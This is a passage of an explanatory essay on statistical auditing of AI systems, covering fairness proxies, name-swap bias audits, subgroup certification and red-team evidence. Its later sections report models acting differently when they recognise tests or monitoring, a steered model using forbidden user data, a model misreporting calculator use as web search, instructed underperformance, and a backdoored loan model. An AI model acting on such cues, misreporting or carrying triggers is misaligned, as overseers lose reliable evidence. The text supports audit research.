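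Lawyers disagree about what New York's circular letter on AI in insurance requires for proxies. Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues (2024), in *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance*, write that insurers should demonstrate that external data do not serve as a prohibited proxy. According to Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Adopts AI Guidance* (2024), the final letter dropped the January draft's duty to demonstrate this and requires insurers only to evaluate how far the data correlate with a protected class. If they find a correlation, they must consider whether a legitimate business necessity requires the data.

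The disagreement may matter less than it seems, because the letter leaves insurers to determine "the appropriate sufficiency thresholds and standards of proof". Its statistical assessment also starts with a search for disproportionate adverse effects, and the insurer may stop if there is no *prima facie* showing of one, meaning evidence that would suffice unless someone rebutted it. If there is such a showing, the insurer needs a legitimate explanation and then has to look for a less discriminatory alternative at least once a year.

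The letter suggests several measures, including the ratio of approval rates, the odds of denial, standardized differences and significance tests. For the insurer with 50 and 60 approvals, the odds of denial are 1.5 times as high in the first group, which sounds serious, but the standardized difference is 0.2, which many researchers would call small, and the z-test is not significant. The regulator encourages insurers to use more than one measure, but an insurer that sets its own threshold could set it so that it has nothing to explain.

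The duty to show that a model does not rely on protected attributes also covers more attributes than the testing does. Debevoise lists disability, marital status and being a victim of domestic violence among the protected classes. But insurers need to test only for classes they can identify or reasonably infer, and the regulator does not expect them to collect extra data. Debevoise concludes that this limits testing to race and perhaps sex. For the other classes, an insurer would need evidence other than outcome statistics, such as knowledge of how the model works.

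The table applies each rule to the same 200 applicants, along with two equivalence tests.

| Rule or test | What the company has to do | Result for 50 against 60 approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule | Keep the ratio at 0.8 or above | No evidence of adverse impact |
| New York City's law (if these were job applicants) | Publish the ratio | 0.83, with no verdict |
| Colorado's 2023 draft, without adjustments | Look for a significant gap of five points or more | Testing ends |
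| New York State's letter | Establish that the model does not use the attribute, by a standard the insurer chooses | Depends on the insurer |
| Equivalence test on the ratio | Fit the 90% interval between 0.8 and 1.25 | Undecided |
| Equivalence test on the gap | Fit the 90% interval within ±5 points | Undecided |

The first three rules require a search or a disclosure. New York's letter puts the burden of proof on the insurer, but that burden has little force if the insurer decides how much proof is enough.

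### Audits that swap names or stated attributes

To test whether a language model reacts to race itself, auditors swap names or stated attributes in its prompts. The result can depend heavily on the rest of the prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) tested commercial and open-source language models as hiring assistants. Earlier studies had suggested that a simple instruction not to discriminate could remove bias. Karvonen and Marks added details to the prompts that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, and an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates.

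When the prompt included these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. An auditor who used only the bare prompt could therefore have found a narrow interval, passed the model, and still been wrong about how it behaves in practice.

The four-fifths rule could miss a direct effect of candidates' names. If an auditor changed only the names, and the model selected 60 percent of one group and 48 percent of the other for interviews, the 12-point difference would be a direct effect of the names. But the ratio of the two rates would be exactly 0.8, so the difference would not be evidence of adverse impact under the rule.

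Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1, by editing the models' internal activations. These are measured gaps, and the true gaps could be larger, so the results do not show equivalence at either margin. To have an 80 percent chance of certifying a model at ±1 point, an auditor would need about 4,300 pairs of applications, assuming a discordance rate of 5 percent and no true effect. The auditor would also have to repeat the test for each kind of prompt the claim covers.

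In their October 2026 work on counterfactual invariance, Demir and colleagues changed stated attributes instead of names. Of their 2,582 pairs of prompts, 1,636 differ in race (Black or white) and 946 in gender. They focused on the 1,737 pairs where the attribute should not matter, such as requests for cooking instructions.

In one experiment, Demir and colleagues tested a *reward model*, which scores answers during training so that a language model learns to produce answers with high scores. They gave the reward model the same answer twice and changed only the race or gender in the prompt, which is close to an ideal swap. The answer scored 0.243 higher on average when the prompt mentioned a white person rather than a Black person, and it scored higher in 69 percent of comparisons. When the prompt mentioned a man rather than a woman, the answer scored 0.236 higher on average and scored higher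 in 74 percent of comparisons.

Only part of this difference affects training. The white prompt raised the score by 0.331 for answers that the language model had written for white users, but by only 0.153 for answers written for Black users. Half the sum of these figures, about 0.24, is a general preference for the white prompt, which cancels out because the training method compares answers only within the same prompt. Half their difference, about 0.09, is a bonus for answers that match the race in the prompt. This bonus remains and teaches the language model to answer the two groups differently.

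Demir and colleagues then trained a small language model with these rewards. They had first trained it on 10,000 conversations that never mention a person, so it began by treating the groups nearly alike. Ordinary training with the rewards made its answers more helpful but also more different across groups. They tried four ways of reducing this effect, all of which slowed it without preventing it.

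The comparison also provides an accidental positive control. The model with ordinary training got worse on all four equal-treatment criteria when judged on its open-ended answers. But it looked less biased than the model it started from on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. An auditor who used only BBQ would have missed the decline. Demir and colleagues conclude that forced-choice tests are not enough to certify invariance.

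Their examples show that such tests can miss differences in how a model describes men and women. The model had been trained to predict nearly the same next word for the male and female versions of a prompt. When asked about the role of a male change management executive, it described general management duties and added that gender does not matter. When asked about a female one, it gave her responsibility for gender inclusion and wrote that women excel at the job because they are better listeners.

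Neither of the paper's two measures could support an equivalence claim without changes. The first is how much the attribute changes the log-odds of "yes", averaged over a benchmark of 70 yes-or-no decisions, so effects in opposite directions cancel. The second uses three language models to judge open-ended answers. Each judge is shown only one answer from a pair and has to predict how it would rate the other. On pairs where the attribute should not matter, all three judges gave the same rating 81 percent of the time, but their agreement beyond chance was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect. Most ratings were near the top of the rating scale, which leaves little room for a difference to appear.

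Neither Karvonen and Marks nor Demir and colleagues show equivalence at a stated margin. Demir and colleagues cite a method that comes closer, in which Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) calculate a high-confidence bound on the probability that a model answers counterfactual prompts without bias, as judged by an automatic detector. For example, if the detector found no bias in 300 randomly drawn sets of prompts, the auditor could say with 95 percent confidence that the detector would find bias in fewer than 1 percent of such sets. But if the detector catches only half of the biased sets, the bound on the share of sets that are actually biased is 2 percent.

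### Certifying many subgroups at once

A model can treat women and men alike on average and still treat young Black women differently. But an auditor who checks dozens of subgroups and reports the ones that look fine will certify some of them by luck. John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès (2024) address this in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*. For a group *G*, they define the disparity as

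ε(*G*) = average of a performance measure in *G* − reference value,

where the measure could be, for example, the approval rate or the share of correct predictions. Their method produces bounds on the disparities that hold for all the groups at once. The auditor can use them to flag groups that the model serves badly or to certify groups that it serves adequately.

The auditor computes the bounds with the bootstrap. In simplified form, the auditor resamples the records many times and notes the largest error in any group's estimate each time, measured in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these largest errors replaces the usual 1.645 in every group's bound. With 20 separate groups, this multiplier is about 2.8. If the groups overlap, as "women" and "women under 25" do, their errors tend to move together, and the multiplier is smaller. A correction that divides the error rate by the number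 of groups does not adjust for this overlap.

To certify that a group is worse off by no more than a given tolerance, the auditor checks that the whole bound lies within that tolerance. With a multiplier of 2.8, this takes about twice as many records per group as a single test. The auditor needs this correction for multiple tests only to say which groups passed, not to claim that all of them did, as with the ten monitoring cues.

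The method also works for very large or even infinite collections of groups, such as every possible age range, but it cannot make up for having too few records. In a group of 27 people with a success rate near 50 percent, the 90 percent interval around an observed gap of zero is about ±16 points, before any correction for multiple groups.

In their October 2026 paper on tolerances, Tang and colleagues analyze COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. One small group in their analysis consists of 27 white women over 45 with high scores. They certify that a high score is correct at least 12 percentage points less often in this group than on average. A group this small can reveal a large violation, but it could not have supported a claim that no such violation existed. They leave out six subgroups with fewer than eight members, so the audit supports no conclusions about those subgroups.

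Tang and colleagues also simulate an audit of many groups, using a common procedure that limits the expected share of false accusations among the groups it flags. They divide 1,000 records among 26 groups of about 38 each. The records have a standard deviation of 1, and the tolerance is 0.25. When every group has a disparity of 0.5, twice the tolerance, their main test flags only 29 percent of the groups on average, so an auditor who treated the unflagged groups as acceptable would be wrong about all of them.

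### Proving a violation and screening for one

Tang and colleagues use different tests to certify a violation and to screen for one. To certify a violation, the auditor calculates a lower confidence bound for the disparity and checks that it exceeds the tolerance.

The screening test splits a group's records into two halves and pairs each record in one half with a record in the other. The differences within the pairs average zero whatever the disparity is, while the sums average twice the disparity. The test always uses a statistic based on the differences, and adds one based on the sums only if the estimated disparity is far enough above the tolerance. When the true disparity is exactly at the tolerance, the test adds the second statistic 8 percent of the time.

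The differences average zero in every group, so they contain no information about the disparity, yet at the paper's settings they alone set off an alarm 5 percent of the time. An ordinary one-sided test with a looser threshold would do better. Its threshold could be set so that it raises alarms as often as the more sensitive version of the screening test when the disparity equals the tolerance. In large samples, it would then detect a disparity two standard errors above the tolerance about 80 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the screening test. It would also raise almost no alarms for groups well within the tolerance. The paper's simulations do not show this because they compare the screening test with an ordinary test at the 5 percent level.

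Tang and colleagues write that swapping the null and alternative hypotheses remains difficult for a powerful screening test. But an auditor can support a basic claim of absence by checking that an ordinary upper confidence bound is below the tolerance.

In the COMPAS data, the conclusion depends on the tolerance. Tang and colleagues test whether a high score is correct more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and report a 90 percent lower bound of 2.51 points for the difference. They certify a violation with a tolerance of one point, but with a tolerance of three points they certify nothing and the screening tests raise no alarm. Because the estimated difference is about 3.8 points, the result at three points does not show that the disparity is acceptable.

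Their bound also appears to leave out sampling error in the rate for white defendants. In the counts published by ProPublica, the news organization that compiled the data, a high score was correct for 1,369 of 2,174 Black defendants and 505 of 854 white defendants. Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. Including sampling error in both rates nearly doubles the standard error, from 1.04 to 1.98 points, and reduces the 90 percent lower bound from 2.51 to about 1.3 points. The 95 percent lower bound is about 0.6 points, too low to certify a violation of the one-point tolerance. The 95 percent upper bound is about 7.1 points, so an auditor could use these data to claim equivalence only with a margin wider than that.

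## Cues that a model is being tested or monitored

An auditor may find that a hiring model treats different names alike in test prompts. If the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, this result may not hold for real applicants, just as Volkswagen's emissions results did not hold on the road. The same doubt applies to every other test of the model, so auditors need evidence that testing and monitoring cues do not change its behaviour.

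Evaluators have already withheld results or declined to assess a model because it showed signs of recognizing tests. Anthropic's *system card* (a developer's report on a model's tests) for Claude Haiku 4.5 left out the full results for scenarios that tempt a model to commit blackmail or worse, because the model often remarked that it was being evaluated (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess another model's alignment for a similar reason. In September 2026, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

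### Five cues in six languages

In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) measured how much such cues change refusals. They put one of five short texts before each request to four open-weight models. All five texts begin "You are a helpful AI assistant." The deployment version contains only that sentence, and the other four add a note about logging or testing.

The outcome is the refusal rate. A language model that could not see the cue labelled the refusals. The harmful set has 199 requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. Each model answered each request once per language and cue, with no randomness in its choice of words. The table gives the average change in the refusal rate from the deployment version, in percentage points.

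| Added note | Harmful requests | Benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| Responses are logged for service quality | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| Responses are logged and a safety team reviews them | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| Configuration tag that identifies a safety test | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| Sentence announcing a scored safety test | +13.8 | +3.9 |

The announcement raised refusals of harmful requests in all 24 combinations of model and language, and the increase was statistically significant in 23. The increase averaged 14.4 points in the Indian languages and 10.6 in English. These models would therefore look more cautious in a safety test they recognize than they are with ordinary users.

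The announcement also includes the warning that "unsafe responses are recorded as safety failures", which shows the model what the testers want. Some of the 13.8 points may come from the model following this hint, which might have the same effect in ordinary use. The two logging notes are better matched because they differ mainly in who reads the logs. The safety-team note raised refusals by 4.6 points more than the service-quality note, with a 95 percent interval from 3.6 to 5.7. But the safety-team note also mentions "compliance with usage policies", so this comparison is not free of hints either.

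### Applying the equivalence test to the logging notice

The service-quality notice had the smallest effect, so it is the natural candidate for an equivalence claim. The claim cannot pass with a margin of two points, because the estimated effect is 2.5 points. Testing against a wider margin requires a standard error, which the paper does not give for this comparison. Garg and colleagues publish the numbers of discordant pairs only for two other comparisons, and they give no confidence interval in percentage points for all 199 requests. They have released every judged response, so anyone can calculate the missing counts and interval.

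Their other results allow a rough calculation. On a subset of 30 requests, the notice raised refusals by 2.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.1 to 6.2. This implies a standard error of about 1.56 points. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of requests, so for all 199 it should be about

1.56 × √(30/199) ≈ 0.6 points.

The same scaling predicts a standard error of 0.52 for the comparison between the two logging notes, close to the 0.54 implied by the published interval. With this scaling, the 90 percent interval for the notice would run from about 1.5 to 3.5 points. The average over the four models is inconclusive at a margin of ±2 points and would pass at ±4.

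An auditor would normally certify one model, not an average of four. Garg and colleagues give an odds ratio with an interval for each model. We can roughly convert these intervals to percentage points if each estimate is about as many standard errors from zero in percentage points as in log-odds.

| Model | Average change (points) | Rough 90% interval | Verdict at ±2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1 | 3.4 to 6.9 | Fail |
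| Gemma-3-27B | 2.4 | 1.1 to 3.7 | Undecided |
| Sarvam-M | 1.5 | 0.1 to 2.9 | Undecided |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.1 | −0.4 to 2.6 | Undecided |

Garg and colleagues correctly report no significant effect of the notice on Sarvam-M and Qwen2.5-72B. Concluding from this that the notice does not affect these two models would be the same mistake as in the small hiring audit.

The verdict also depends on the judge. When a second language model labelled the 30-request subset, the estimated effect fell from 2.9 points to 0.7, although the two judges agreed on 94 percent of labels. If the estimate were 0.7 for all 199 requests, the interval would run from about −0.2 to 1.6, which is within the ±2 margin, so the notice would pass. The test also had no version with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, so some of the 2.5 points may come from adding any sentence at all.

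### Recognizing a test, mentioning it and acting on it

A model may recognize a test without mentioning it, and it may recognize or mention the test without changing its behaviour. Heidari and colleagues studied six open-weight models with between 7 and 49 billion parameters. To measure recognition, they built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an evaluator. They used the probe to distinguish real ChatGPT conversations from the prompts of an honesty test. At the best layer of each model, the probe correctly ranked a random pair, one from each set, more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The two sets also differ in topic, style and length, which may explain part of the probe's success.

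The models rarely mentioned being tested. Each gave 3,000 answers to the honesty prompts, and a judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers. The probe also poorly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models even the best layer did no better than a random direction. An auditor therefore cannot conclude that a model did not recognize a test just because the transcript never mentions testing.

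To test for causal influence, Heidari and colleagues *steered* four of the models by adding a chosen direction to their internal activations as they wrote. Steering towards "evaluation" raised spoken awareness of being tested by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The judge scored only what the models wrote about being tested, not whether their answers were honest. The experiment therefore shows that the direction can affect what a model says about tests, but not whether it affects how the model does the task.

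Anthropic's evidence suggests that a model does not reliably behave well when it recognizes a test. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, researchers used a tool that translates a model's activations into text. They applied it mostly to an early version's transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning. In one long simulated conversation with an emotionally dependent user, the model behaved well, while the translated activations described the conversation as a graded exercise. In other cases, the translations indicated that the model thought it was being tested on whether it would refuse, and it complied anyway. Because the transcripts were selected, they do not show how common either pattern is.

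*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitoring cue. The researchers measured how often 15 open-weight models tailored an answer to a user's apparent preferences without saying so in their written reasoning. All the models did this more often when the preference came from a tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's message. Telling a model that its reasoning would be monitored changed the gap between the two rates by at most seven percentage points. A cue that changed both rates equally would leave this gap the same, so an auditor would need to test each rate separately.

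Gema and colleagues also removed most answers in which the reasoning mentioned an evaluation, which in one condition was 14.1 percent of one model's answers. Their main result hardly changed, which suggests that it did not depend much on those answers. But this kind of filter cannot remove answers in which a model recognized the test without saying so.

### When the version without the cue is also a test

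An auditor can't get a clean comparison by removing a monitoring cue from a prompt, because the prompts with and without the cue are both part of a test, and the model may behave as if observed in both. Tests for reliance on race don't have this problem, because an auditor can be confident that an application from a white applicant does not read as one from a Black applicant.

Suppose the model behaves as if observed in a share *r* of the runs with the cue and a share *s* of the runs without it. If being observed changes the rate of bad outcomes by Δ, the auditor will on average measure

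observed difference = (*r* − *s*) × Δ.

The formula is the same as for an imperfect judge, with suspicion in place of labelling errors. If the cue always works (*r* = 1) but half the runs without it already look like a test (*s* = 0.5), a true effect of three points appears as 1.5. With 2,000 pairs, a discordance rate of 6.5 percent and a margin of ±2 points, such a chatbot would pass about 22 percent of audits, compared with less than 0.1 percent without the dilution. With 16,000 pairs, it would pass about 80 percent.

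The pass would correctly show that adding that sentence to those prompts changes compliance by less than two points, but it would give the wrong answer to the question the auditor probably cares about, which is whether the model behaves the same when it classifies the situation as unobserved.

If the auditor knew *s*, they could divide by 1 − *s*, as with a judge of known accuracy. Usually they don't, but they can report how much suspicion the verdict can tolerate. In the worked example with 2,000 pairs, the upper limit was 1.44 points. The chatbot still passes at ±2 if

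1.44 / (1 − *s*) < 2,

which means that *s* must be below 28 percent. A sceptic can then argue about whether 28 percent is plausible, instead of making a general complaint that the model might have known.

It may well be implausible. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts as real use or evaluation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. For each of several traditional evaluations, it labelled between 98.9 and 100 percent of the transcripts as evaluation. If *s* were 99 percent, even the 30-point effect of the chatbot copy trained to misbehave would appear as 0.3 points.

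The true share is probably lower, since a model that can identify a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while working on a task. Garg and colleagues found that announcing a test raised refusals by 13.8 points, even though their requests came from a public dataset of harmful prompts and must often have looked like tests already. This is some evidence that the models did not already behave as if tested in every run, unless the announcement worked purely as a hint.

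*Value Leakage* (2026) studies how language models' own values bias their answers. When the researchers added a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation, the measured bias fell sharply. They conclude that hidden awareness of being tested is unlikely to have driven the bias in the original runs, because the note would have made no difference if the models had already been aware.

That argument rules out that the model was suspicious in every original run, but not that it was suspicious in some of them. For example, suppose the note lowers a bias score from 20 to 5. The model may have been suspicious in none of the original runs, in which case its unobserved bias is 20. Or it may have been suspicious in half of them, with a bias of 5 in those runs and 35 in the rest. An auditor who accepted the first explanation could estimate the bias in ordinary use at 20 when it is really 35.

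### Prompts from real use

The most direct remedy is to make the version without the cue look like ordinary use, preferably by drawing it from ordinary use. Williams and colleagues take real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying information removed, cut each one off after a user message, and have a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12 percent of these simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.38 percent of real ones.

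An auditor could test a monitoring cue by comparing such conversations with copies that include the cue. If the model already behaved as if observed in 5 percent of the unchanged conversations, a three-point effect would appear as 2.85 points, which is a tolerable loss. However, 5 percent is the share that the model labelled as tests when asked, and it might be a poor estimate of how often suspicion affects its behaviour.

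Real conversations also contain few of the situations that matter most. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10 percent). Selecting the dangerous requests would help, but would make the set less like ordinary use. Tools are also difficult to simulate, because a reply may depend on files or websites that have since changed. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools, and gave it the original conversation, the code as it was at the time and other records. The results were realistic enough that a model trying to pick out the real continuation chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time.

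Outside auditors usually have no access to users' conversations with a developer's models. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. When they used it to forecast how often deployed models misbehave, their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data.

### Comparison with deployment records

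Once a model is in use, an auditor can check whether it behaves as it did in the tests. Williams and colleagues did this for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4. Over three releases, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would match the previous model's did about as well overall, because many rates hardly changed.

The researchers' worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments. A difference between a model's behavior in tests and in real use therefore does not show that the model reacted to being tested.

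Agreement between tests and deployment can also be misleading. The error for calculator hacking was only 0.03 percentage points, so the two rates would have counted as equivalent under a margin of ±2 points. Rare misbehaviour needs a margin relative to its rate. Deployment records are also available only after release, too late to help decide whether to release the model.

### Telling the model that it is not being tested

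If the auditor cannot make a test look like real use, they can compare how the model responds when told explicitly that the conversation is an evaluation and when told that it is not. This should increase *r* − *s*. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to write a symbol when it recognized a test. Telling the model that it was not being tested nearly eliminated the symbol.

Donnelly and colleagues also tried telling the model that it was deployed, but this worked much less well than telling it that it was not being evaluated. They suggest that a model can believe it is deployed and still believe it is being evaluated.

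*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similarly strong effect in Llama 3.3 70B. Instructing the model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge reduced its accuracy from 58.6 to 15.6 percent. Adding a sentence that suggested the model was deployed recovered 83 percent of the loss, bringing accuracy back to about 51 percent.

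In both experiments the researchers trained or instructed the model to respond to signs of a test, so the results may not apply to ordinary models. Nguyen and colleagues also note that asking a model whether it is being tested can itself suggest a test. Telling the model that it is not being tested may do the same, because users seldom have a reason to say so. An auditor could include the plain prompt and an irrelevant sentence alongside the two statements, and require every comparison to stay within the margin. If only the denial changes the model's behaviour, the auditor has found a difference that the ordinary comparison would have missed, but would need further tests to tell whether the model treated the denial as true or as permission.

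### Steering away from suspicion

Steering might reduce suspicion without adding anything to the prompt. For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers suppressed several *features* (internal patterns of activity) that they had linked to recognizing tests, then ran automated audits of the steered model. In one scenario, the model had to improve a content filter and had access to user data marked "Do Not Use". It normally refused to use the data, but when researchers suppressed a feature for fake or suspicious content, it used the data and wrote that this violated the policy.

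Suppressing these features made concerning behaviour more common overall, but never more common than in the older Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1. That limit is useful to someone choosing between Anthropic's models, but it doesn't establish equivalence, which requires comparing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with itself under two conditions. A model can behave better than its predecessors while still relying heavily on test cues.

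Anthropic also checked whether the features mattered without steering, using 1,000 responses to 100 prompts designed to tempt an earlier version of the model. Among responses that did not mention being tested, the features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. The company concluded that they explain a small part of the variation and that it needs more realistic tests. It also noted that the cause might not be strategic deception, since recognizing a test might remind the model of its principles. An auditor checking for reliance does not need to know which explanation is right, because the behaviour changes either way.

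The effect of steering may depend on the kind of misbehaviour. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (released in April 2026), suppressing the model's awareness of tests and monitoring made it cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned evaluations significantly more often than earlier models. Anthropic also described Claude Mythos 5's awareness of evaluation and grading as significant and "not always verbalized".

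Steering is also hard to limit to one concept. When Nguyen and colleagues steered Llama along their probe's direction, they recovered less than 5 percent of the lost accuracy. The best single feature recovered about 25 percent, but a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered almost 22 percent, so much of the effect may be unrelated to awareness of tests. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering a model along features for flattery raised its awareness of evaluation about as much as steering along features for scheming did. Strong steering can also damage a model. One model that Heidari and colleagues steered returned empty answers at some settings.

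An auditor who steers a model needs controls for the steering. One is to steer with unrelated features at similar strength, which shows how much behaviour changes when the activations are merely disturbed. Another is to train a copy of the model to react to the monitoring cue, then check whether steering restores the behaviour the copy shows when it does not detect monitoring. If steering fails on the copy, finding no change in the real model is only weak evidence that suspicion did not affect the audit.

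## What a passed test does not cover

Even if a model never detects that it is being tested, a pass covers only behaviour common enough to appear in the sample. It also applies only to the model, prompts and setting that the auditor tested.

### Behaviour too rare to appear

Suppose an auditor runs 2,000 pairs of prompts, with and without a monitoring cue, and the two versions have the same outcome every time. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero, so the auditor needs another way to bound the effect. One way is to work out which rates of reliance would have made such a clean result unlikely. If the outcome differs in a share *p* of all pairs, and the pairs are independent, the probability of seeing no difference in *n* pairs is

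(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With 95 percent confidence, the auditor can exclude any *p* that makes this probability smaller than 5 percent. At the boundary, *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the boundary is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand described this *rule of three* in a medical journal in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues advise surgeons to remember the rule when they read that an operation had no complications. The paper applies it to samples of more than 30 patients.

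For 2,000 clean pairs the bound is 0.15 percent, so the cue could still change the outcome in up to 1,500 of every million uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need three million clean pairs. A single difference among the 2,000 pairs would raise the 2,000-pair bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 0.24 percent.

The bound does cover effects that cancel out across prompts. On any prompt, the rate at which the two versions differ is at least as large as the cue's effect on the probability of "yes", whether the cue raises or lowers it. The average size of the effect, ignoring its direction, is therefore also below 0.15 percentage points.

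### The evidential ceiling

In a red-team evaluation, people or programs try to provoke harmful answers from a model. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asks how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. Kaur defines the *evidential ceiling* as the largest factor by which one result, obtained on a fixed budget, can change the odds that a model is unacceptable.

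Suppose the harm rate is either *p*₁, which is unacceptable, or *p*₀, which is acceptable. A clean result multiplies the odds of the unacceptable rate by the *likelihood ratio*

Λ = [(1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀)]ⁿ.

The ratio Λ is strong evidence of safety when it is near 0 and no evidence when it is 1. When both rates are small, Λ is roughly e to the power −*n*(*p*₁ − *p*₀). If the harm is so rare that neither rate would produce many cases in *n* trials, the exponent is close to zero and Λ is close to 1. The table applies the formula to 2,000 clean trials, with the acceptable rate set at half the unacceptable one, as in Kaur's examples.

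| Unacceptable rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the rate is unacceptable, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.00004 | below 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.37 | 27% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.90 | 47.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.99 | 49.8% |

Kaur also uses a simpler standard, the probability that a model with a given harm rate produces no harmful answers during the evaluation and is wrongly certified. To keep this probability below 5 percent at a harm rate of 1 percent, an evaluation needs 299 prompts, close to the 300 given by the rule of three. Seven of the eight public test sets Kaur examined are large enough. At a harm rate of 0.1 percent, an evaluation needs 2,995 prompts, and none of the eight has that many.

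Kaur then calculates the lowest rate at which a clean result can be useful. If the budget allows *N* trials and a clean result has to at least halve the odds, the boundary is

*p*₁ ≈ ln 2 / [*N* × (1 − *r*)],

where *r* is the acceptable rate divided by the unacceptable one. With 100,000 trials and *r* = 0.5, this is about 1.4 in 100,000, or 14 cases in a million uses. Halving the odds is a fairly weak requirement. Under the 5 percent limit on false certification, the same 100,000 trials reach down only to about 3 in 100,000.

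The boundary depends on the number of trials, and with a million trials it would be 1.4 in a million. Kaur describes certification below the boundary as infeasible in principle with anything like the current number of trials. Running a model is cheap, so the harder part of reaching a million trials is probably finding a million prompts that differ enough to count as separate trials.

### Tests that discriminate better

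The auditor can also move the boundary by choosing better tests. Kaur replaces the two harm rates with *q*₁, the probability that a test procedure provokes harm from an unacceptable model, and *q*₀, the same probability for an acceptable one. The formula becomes

Λ = [(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ.

Suppose an expert's campaign of attacks would succeed against 90 percent of unacceptable models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unacceptable ninefold. If unacceptable models showed reliance on 0.1 percent of fixed prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05 percent, the auditor would need about 4,400 clean results to cut the odds as much. But if the campaign also succeeded against 85 percent of acceptable models, even five failed campaigns would cut the odds less than ninefold. These figures are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements. To estimate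 the two success rates, *q*₁ and *q*₀, for a real audit, the auditor needs models with deliberately planted reliance and models known to be acceptable.

A campaign that finds no reliance is evidence that the model is acceptable, but it does not bound how often reliance occurs in ordinary use. To get such a bound, an auditor can focus on the prompts where reliance is most plausible. Suppose that only requests about weapons could trigger it, and that these make up 1 percent of use. If 2,000 pairs of such requests are all clean, the bound is 0.15 percent of that 1 percent, or 15 cases per million uses. The same number of clean pairs sampled from all requests would give a bound of 1,500 per million. The improvement depends entirely on the assumption that the other 99 percent of requests don't trigger reliance, so that assumption needs evidence too.

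### When the trials are not independent

These calculations assume independent trials. If the 2,000 pairs come from 100 templates with 20 variants each, and the variants of a template always behave alike, the auditor has only 100 independent trials and the bound is 3 percent.

With a weaker correlation of 0.1, the correction used for TOST divides the sample size by 2.9 and gives a bound of about 0.43 percent. Kaur warns that this correction is only approximate for counts and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the rate varies from template to template. That model gives a bound of about 0.28 percent. But a clean result can't be used to estimate the correlation, because the auditor has seen no differences that could cluster. Without other evidence about the correlation, the cautious choice is to count templates.

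The unit of counting can also be unclear. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful behaviour on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, so readers cannot calculate what share of the 1,640 answers were harmful. In an expert's campaign, each attempt builds on the last, so a hundred attempts count as one trial. A second trial requires somebody to start again without knowing what the first campaign found.

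### Reliance on inputs that nobody sampled

The rule of three bounds how often reliance occurs when prompts arrive at random. It does not protect against someone who knows which rare input changes the model's behaviour and deliberately uses it.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train its loan model. The company could deliver an accurate model with a hidden trigger, then sell applicants advice on adjusting the last digits of the requested amount so that the model approves the loan. The bank's random checks would almost certainly miss this, because inputs with the trigger are extremely rare in ordinary data.

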